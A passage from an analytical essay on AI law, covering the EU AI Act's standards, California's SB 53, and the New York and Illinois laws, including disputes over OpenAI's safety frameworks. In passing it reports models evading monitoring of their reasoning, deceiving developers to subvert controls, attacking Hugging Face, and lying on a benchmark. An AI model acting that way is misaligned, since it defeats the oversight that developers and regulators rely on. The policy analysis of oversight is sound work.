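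It is also legally unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. Article 40 attaches it to the technical requirements in one section of the Act, while Article 17 is in the next. The 2026 amendment refers to standards that give a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently expect EN 18286 to count, but they did not change the original sentence in Article 40.

### Expertise or endogeneity?

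American employment law absorbed corporate practices, a process called legal endogeneity, without Congress deciding that it should. The EU decided in advance that a committee that includes companies would work out much of what compliance means, so it may have built legal endogeneity into its rules deliberately.

Critics think the committee makes political choices and labels them technical. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. For the hiring tool, the largest acceptable difference between the shortlisting rates of men and women is a question about equality. The standard's drafters answer it if they set a limit, and otherwise the provider does. Engineers have no special authority on such a question, and few campaign groups can afford to send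 someone to years of meetings. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which makes it harder to defend them as mere technical advice.

Defenders of leaving the details to a standards committee can reply that legislators do not know how to test ranking software and would write rules that soon went out of date. The Commission defines the committee's task, reviews the resulting standard and can refuse to have it listed. It can also adopt its own "common specifications" in some circumstances under Article 41. The committee did more than approve what companies were already doing, since it wrote EN 18286 for the Act's own requirements instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI.

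The defence is convincing for most of a quality management standard, because people who have run such systems are well placed to say how to control versions or keep test records. It is much weaker for deciding how much bias or error society should accept, particularly when companies also assess themselves. A company can help write the standard, apply it to its own product and certify the result, and a public official may look at that product only after someone complains. The Commission's review is a safeguard that American employment law lacked, but it will protect applicants only if officials examine the judgements about acceptable bias and error as closely as the technical text.

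### The postponement

The slow drafting also changed when the law takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the main duties back:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
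| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs more than was justified. In 2025, the Commission had proposed letting the duties start earlier if it found that enough standards and guidance were ready. The final law has fixed dates, so further delays in the committee will not automatically postpone the duties again.

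An exemption for older systems makes the delay of 12 or 16 months more significant. If the hiring company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards, even when a redesign would make the product fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

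The Omnibus also lightened the duties for smaller firms. Previously, only microenterprises could use a simplified quality management system, but most small and medium-sized companies now can, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. The Commission still has to specify which elements they may simplify. It must also publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply.

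There is little public evidence of what providers had built by the original deadline or have put off since. Several large technology companies had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including Anthropic, which announced its own in January 2025. These certificates show that an outside auditor has examined a management system, but they do not give a presumption of conformity under the Act. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, had prepared a *Quality management system guideline* with a self-assessment questionnaire, and a law firm's article in National Law Review warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who followed that advice, because providers do not need a quality management system until the duties apply, and those that self-assess do not have to publish theirs.

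## California's SB 53: the firm writes its own rules and must follow them

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves the details of compliance to each developer of the most advanced models, whereas the EU leaves those for high-risk systems to a standards committee. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI.

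### Who the law covers and what it requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only a "large" frontier developer must write a framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

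The law deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder. A chatbot that harms many users one at a time therefore falls outside the definition.

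| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
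| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for some staff | Large developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Several cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, and reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Others include outside assessment, protection against theft, incidents, and the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight during internal use. Only one subject concerns the compliance function itself, the "internal governance practices" that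 ensure the company carries out the rest. The law does not mention a risk officer or an internal auditor, whereas the EU Code describes four separate responsibilities.

The incident reports and the summaries on internal deployment go to the Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is injured or killed, or if the event causes harm on the catastrophic scale. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody may therefore not be reportable, whereas the EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

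### How a company's own text comes to bind it

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test any model that might help a novice make a pathogen. SB 53 doesn't require that test, but it does require the developer to "comply with" its framework, so the attorney general can sue if the developer releases such a model without the test.

The developer can also delete the promise. It must then publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. The law does not require advance notice of the change, so a developer could apparently drop the promise one day, release the model the next, and publish the justification weeks later.

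SB 53 makes firms follow their plans, which the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals does not. It sets no standard for how good a plan must be, whereas the federal meat rule does. A framework that skipped one of the ten subjects would presumably breach the law, but covering all ten weakly would probably be enough to comply.

A separate rule forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. That rule has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the exception does not cover breaking the framework itself. A company that honestly misreads its framework may therefore escape a penalty for saying it complied but still face one for the violation. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

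### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Newsom instead asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include its findings. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states.

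The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, explains that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check what the companies tell them. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It creates no power to inspect developers and requires no audits, so officials depend on what the company and its staff report and what the public notices.

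In other respects the law builds on what companies were already doing. In the opening findings, the legislature describes published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, and gives inconsistent reporting as the reason to make them compulsory. Edelman had to infer legal endogeneity from decades of court opinions, but here the legislature acknowledged the companies' influence in the statute. The companies had also borrowed parts of the practice from each other. In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

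### The staff channel and who may use it

SB 53 requires a channel for staff to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or violating the act. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in them. This avoids the flaw in Meritor's grievance procedure, which apparently required Mechelle Vinson to complain to the man she was accusing. The act does not specify what the directors must do with the reports.

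The law also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to an action against her, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. She may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate, but the law does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

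Critics object that very few people have these rights. They apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a biosecurity tester, but it excludes contractors and may also exclude an engineer who trains the model and notices that somebody has discarded a worrying result.

California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of law. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the engineer is protected if she reports that the company skipped a promised test, but much less so if she reports a danger the framework never mentions. A vaguer framework also makes it harder for most staff to show that they were reporting a violation.

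### Legal documents and main safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by publishing a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic removed from the Responsible Scaling Policy its promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. SB 53's duty to justify changes presumably did not apply, since Anthropic had designated the Frontier Compliance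 Framework to satisfy the law, but the company gave its reasons anyway.

Outsiders have mostly judged Google, Meta and xAI by their main policies. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 would not easily settle such a dispute, because it lets each developer define when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

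xAI offers an example from before the law took effect. Its August 2025 policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A numerical limit made the exception easy for outsiders to spot, but it also gave the company a number to stay just below.

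Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025, before SB 53 passed. It does not feature in Gallagher's list of broken commitments.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety policy. It was more than a year old when the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties in California and, as a public summary, under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as the foundation of its approach and the new one as applying the relevant parts to particular legal duties. Side by side, they differ in several ways:

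| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
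| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation, which has none |
| What happens at each level | Lists types of safeguard for High; at Critical, halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards, with none assigned to a particular tier |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under stated conditions | No provision |

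OpenAI's legal document is broader than its Preparedness Framework. It includes much smaller disasters and treats loss of control as a separate risk, whereas the framework splits it among several lesser "research categories". It also has no clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards because a competitor has done so.

However, its commitments are softer. OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and "may" seek the views of outside experts. It describes its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework also has hedges, such as a note that its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist, but it describes the kinds of safeguard to expect at each level.

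The governance differs too. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Any employee can raise a concern about a breach or request a summary of the test results, whereas SB 53 protects a far smaller group. The Frontier Governance Framework puts the legal department in charge of updates and refers readers to the older policy for who approves a release. For the EU, it assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. That board is some distance from the people who train and test the models, though it may know the European rules well.

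### February: a disputed line about coding models

Before the legal document existed, the Midas Project used the Preparedness Framework for what could have become the first test of SB 53. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not sure that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

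For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken its own framework.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, called the policy's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version.

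The phrase does appear in the policy, in the column next to the list of safeguards, which describes the risk that a skilled hacking model with long-range autonomy could get round OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguards entry itself doesn't require that combination, though the row as a whole could plausibly be read that way. Another table in the policy already lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models with High capabilities, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry adds rather little.

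AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent summary written soon after the policy came out, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but added "probably". The wording was therefore not perfectly clear to at least one careful reader with no stake in the dispute. Others saw no ambiguity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, was among those who rejected OpenAI's explanation.

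Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI left the model in the lower category for autonomy despite this doubt, which was less cautious than its approach to hacking, where doubt was enough to put the model in the higher category.

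The answer mattered because OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the event, which it conceded would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The company told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards before its models attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

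### September: the missing tiers

The Midas Project's next allegations concerned the new legal document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Since May, the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any of the four categories.

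OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how those practices fitted the legal requirements.

This is a fairly good answer for cyberattacks. The description of Tier 3 closely follows the older policy's description of Critical, the level OpenAI gave Astra, so a reader can work out the missing tier. The same is true of biological weapons, where Tier 2 corresponds to High. Readers can't work out the tier for loss of control this way, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent scale. OpenAI published no tier for that risk, but its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* did report that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning in adversarial tests. The ability to evade such monitoring is part of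 the description of Tier 2 for loss of control.

Whether that breaks the law depends on the Frontier Governance Framework and on SB 53 itself. In the framework, OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model, and it could argue that assigning one was not "appropriate and practicable". There is no tier to assign for manipulation. But SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the developer's assessments under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned tiers internally, it should probably have disclosed them. If it did not, it would need to explain why it wrote a scale and did not use it for three consecutive releases.

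It is also unclear what the missing tiers would have changed, because the document assigns no safeguards to any tier. A published "Tier 2" would have informed the public but not required OpenAI to take any specific action.

### Does the law reward vague text?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little of a company, which must adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. This makes the law easy to obey, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might later want to break.

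The two disputes suggest that vague text benefits developers. In February OpenAI had to defend its reading of a specific entry in a table, but by September it could rely on a document that included the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". That document appeared less than four months after the first accusation, and Anthropic's thinner document appeared within weeks of the law taking effect. This does not prove that the law caused the softer wording. Anthropic's document preceded any dispute, and OpenAI also had to describe its compliance with the EU Code. Both companies also kept their more detailed policies. OpenAI's legal document added loss of control and smaller disasters to the risks it had covered before, so in its case the law seems to have made the commitments broader but weaker.

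If a rule is exact and forces a costly pause whenever a test crosses a line, the firm is under pressure to get a favourable test result rather than to interpret the wording in its favour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Such pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's confidence, based on substitute tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

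The ban on false statements limits how much a company gains from having two documents. It covers any materially misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which on a natural reading includes claims about a voluntary policy. OpenAI would risk violating the ban if it told the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, although it could still say less about the framework.

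Gallagher proposes that somebody other than the companies should write minimum standards, as an independent board writes American accounting rules under the financial regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best methods. Both views leave room for a modest fix. The state could leave thresholds and safeguards to each developer but require it to publish, for every model and every risk, the level it assigned, the evidence and who made the decision. This would make it much harder for a developer to leave part of its framework unused, though it would not strengthen a weak framework.

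### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. In the EU, a developer that breaches its duties under Article 55 faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The table treats a euro as a dollar and compares a developer just above the revenue threshold with one that earns $20 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic was reported to be approaching in early 2026:

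| Annual revenue | California, one violation | California, 12 violations | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $12 million (2.4%) | $15 million (3%) |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | $12 million (0.06%) | $600 million (3%) |

The larger company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A court would have to find 600 violations to reach the European maximum.

The number of violations therefore matters, but the law does not specify how to count them. The Midas Project's September allegations could count as three violations, one for each release, or as 12, one for each missing tier. Neither total would influence a release decision at a company of that size. If the law deters such companies, it will probably be because a public finding that they broke their own safety rules would alarm customers, investors and other regulators. The penalty clause does not apply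 to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although their staff can sue over retaliation.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Both proposals address a gap in the law, because its definition of an incident depends heavily on death and injury.

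The request was a reversal for OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025 and had warned Newsom that start-ups often could not afford to comply. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the new duties could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller competitors. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

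The moat argument is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. It is stronger if California lowers the threshold or the duties spread to other laws. The request could also serve OpenAI because it was by then already tightening its own controls at considerable expense, and a legal duty would make its large rivals pay for similar ones. In June it had also proposed a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A company that expects a national law to copy California's has good reason to help write the state law. None of this makes the proposals bad, but legislators should ask which of the company's own practices they would be turning into law, and whether those practices work.

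### Advice on making verification real

The Carnegie study, published in November 2026, is mainly about how to carry out the law. It identifies three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. *Trust but Verify* also calls on California to build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

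The law gives officials limited means to follow this advice. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of California's. No agency has express power to decide how detailed a framework must be, so for now the companies decide this themselves, unless the attorney general persuades a court to require more detail.

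The people who interpret the law also move between the state, the companies and the research groups. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the *California Report*, co-wrote the Carnegie study and has since joined Anthropic. Another of the study's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. Some of this movement is unavoidable because few people understand both frontier models and public policy, but such influential intermediaries also make legal endogeneity more likely. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual, anonymised reports on incidents and on what staff have reported, which will provide the first public data on how the law is working.

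## New York and Illinois: a state office and a compulsory outside audit

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but assigns nobody to check that it does. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law, including its definitions and the ten subjects that a framework must address, but both have added a way to check compliance. New York is setting up a state office, and Illinois requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027 and the Illinois audits a year later, so evidence on whether such checks work must come from other laws, chiefly New York City's law on hiring software.

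### The office in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter at first than in its final version. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the bill required "reasonable" safety protocols, so a firm could have broken the law by writing a poor one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version is much closer to California's law and contains neither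 the audit nor the reasonableness requirement.

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, and it publishes a yearly report starting in 2028. It can also write regulations, whereas no California agency can regulate the content of frameworks under SB 53. The act expressly lets the office consider requiring more information from developers, such as details after an incident or a copy of the framework. The office could probably use this power to make a developer publish the risk level of every model, which OpenAI did not do under its legal framework in 2026. It is much less clear whether the office could also set a minimum standard for safeguards.

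California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The difference may help New York's office, because the words "in detail" give an official grounds to object to a framework full of phrases like "where appropriate". However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two duties as identical, and most developers will presumably publish one document for both states.

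Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, much as banks and insurers pay for the rest of the department. Each must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the developer's owners and three contacts, the first of whom receives officials' enquiries. The act does not require any of the contacts to be senior or to answer for compliance, so a junior lawyer could serve as one, but not as a compliance officer under Meta's 2020 order. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

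New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. New York's deadline is shorter, but the state keeps California's narrow definition of an incident. Its amended act also omits California's anonymous reporting channel for staff and its rules on retaliation, both of which Illinois adopted.

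The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The main differences are in who checks and how much a violation costs:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The developer, on ten subjects listed in the law | The developer, on the same subjects; the state office can add regulations | The developer, on the same subjects |
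| Who checks | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | The state office reviews reports; the attorney general can sue | An outside auditor every year from 2028; the attorney general can sue |
| What the developer reports to the state | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a redacted audit report |
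| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York, and it also applies to a missing audit |

The higher penalty for repeat violations makes some difference. If a court counted the Midas Project's September allegations against OpenAI as 12 violations, the maximum penalty would be $12 million in California but $34 million under the New York or Illinois scale. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $34 million is still only 0.17% of that revenue.

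### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which would make them costly for a developer to avoid.

The audit covers only the section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, summarise internal-use risks and avoid false statements. Incident reporting and the staff channel are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and, if there were deviations, recommend improvements to the developer's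 compliance processes.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge and have real power. The act does not directly require a developer to appoint a responsible officer, but a developer without one would probably get a poor assessment. The assessment of controls may be the most useful part of the audit, because it applies even if the framework is vague.

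Illinois requires auditors to assess only whether a firm followed its policy, not whether the policy is good enough. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards".

Suppose the developer whose framework promises tests by outside biologists also promises to wait for their report before release, but releases one model two days before the report arrives. A second developer states in its framework only that it "may consult experts where appropriate", and consults nobody. The auditor would have to consider whether the first developer's early release was a material deviation, but could find nothing wrong with the second developer's conduct. A reader of the two published summaries might well conclude that the second developer was safer.

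Checking whether a firm followed its policy is still useful. In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could argue only about the wording of a table and OpenAI's account of its own tests. An auditor could have read the internal evidence on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy and recorded which reading of the policy staff had used at the time. But a yearly audit might not have reported this until months after the release, and the act does not require a developer to withdraw or delay a model because of a bad report.

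Like SB 53, the Illinois act sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so a company that honestly describes poor safeguards can pass the audit. Closing that gap would require someone to define adequate safeguards. The Center for American Entrepreneurship warns in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* that the audits could be inconsistent or even meaningless without a clear and trusted evaluation framework. That objection is stronger against an audit of whether safeguards are adequate than against the Illinois audit, which measures a company against its own text.

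One proposed source of standards is a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested this in the summer of 2026 and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves want Congress to create an expert agency. The industry's enthusiasm is a reason for some caution. FINRA needs a federal regulator to approve its rules, but an AI body without a similar overseer would let the largest developers write the standard by which auditors judge them.

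### Access and secrecy

Under the Illinois act, the auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for documents that would help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare documents or defend a disputed finding. The act grants no express right to interview staff or inspect systems. An auditor who only reads the minutes of a safety meeting may not learn, for example, that nobody had time to read the test results.

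Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

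The act entitles officials only to a redacted version of the report, even on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The public will see much more of these reports than it does of Meta's privacy assessments, but the regulator is entitled to less than the FTC gets from Meta. It would make sense to let the state read the full report, since officials cannot judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing the redacted text.

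### Who is qualified, and who pays

An auditor in Illinois must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms, but financial auditors apply many detailed rules, need a licence, and face inspections by a public board if they audit listed companies. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Existing standards cover how to plan an audit and document evidence, but not how to judge whether testers tried hard enough to make a model misbehave. The first auditors and their clients will have to decide how to judge this, and a court may later treat their method as best practice, much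 as American judges did with grievance procedures.

Auditors are scarce partly because few people can test frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or used to. The small field also makes independence harder, because an auditor may hope for a job or a testing contract from the company it is auditing. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. The act does not require the state to approve the choice or limit how long an auditor may serve the same client.

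An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these gaps matter. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random group of plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show which change mattered most. Illinois could copy the random assignment and central fees, since large developers already pay the agency's costs, but an auditor's judgement would be harder to repeat than a pollution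 measurement.

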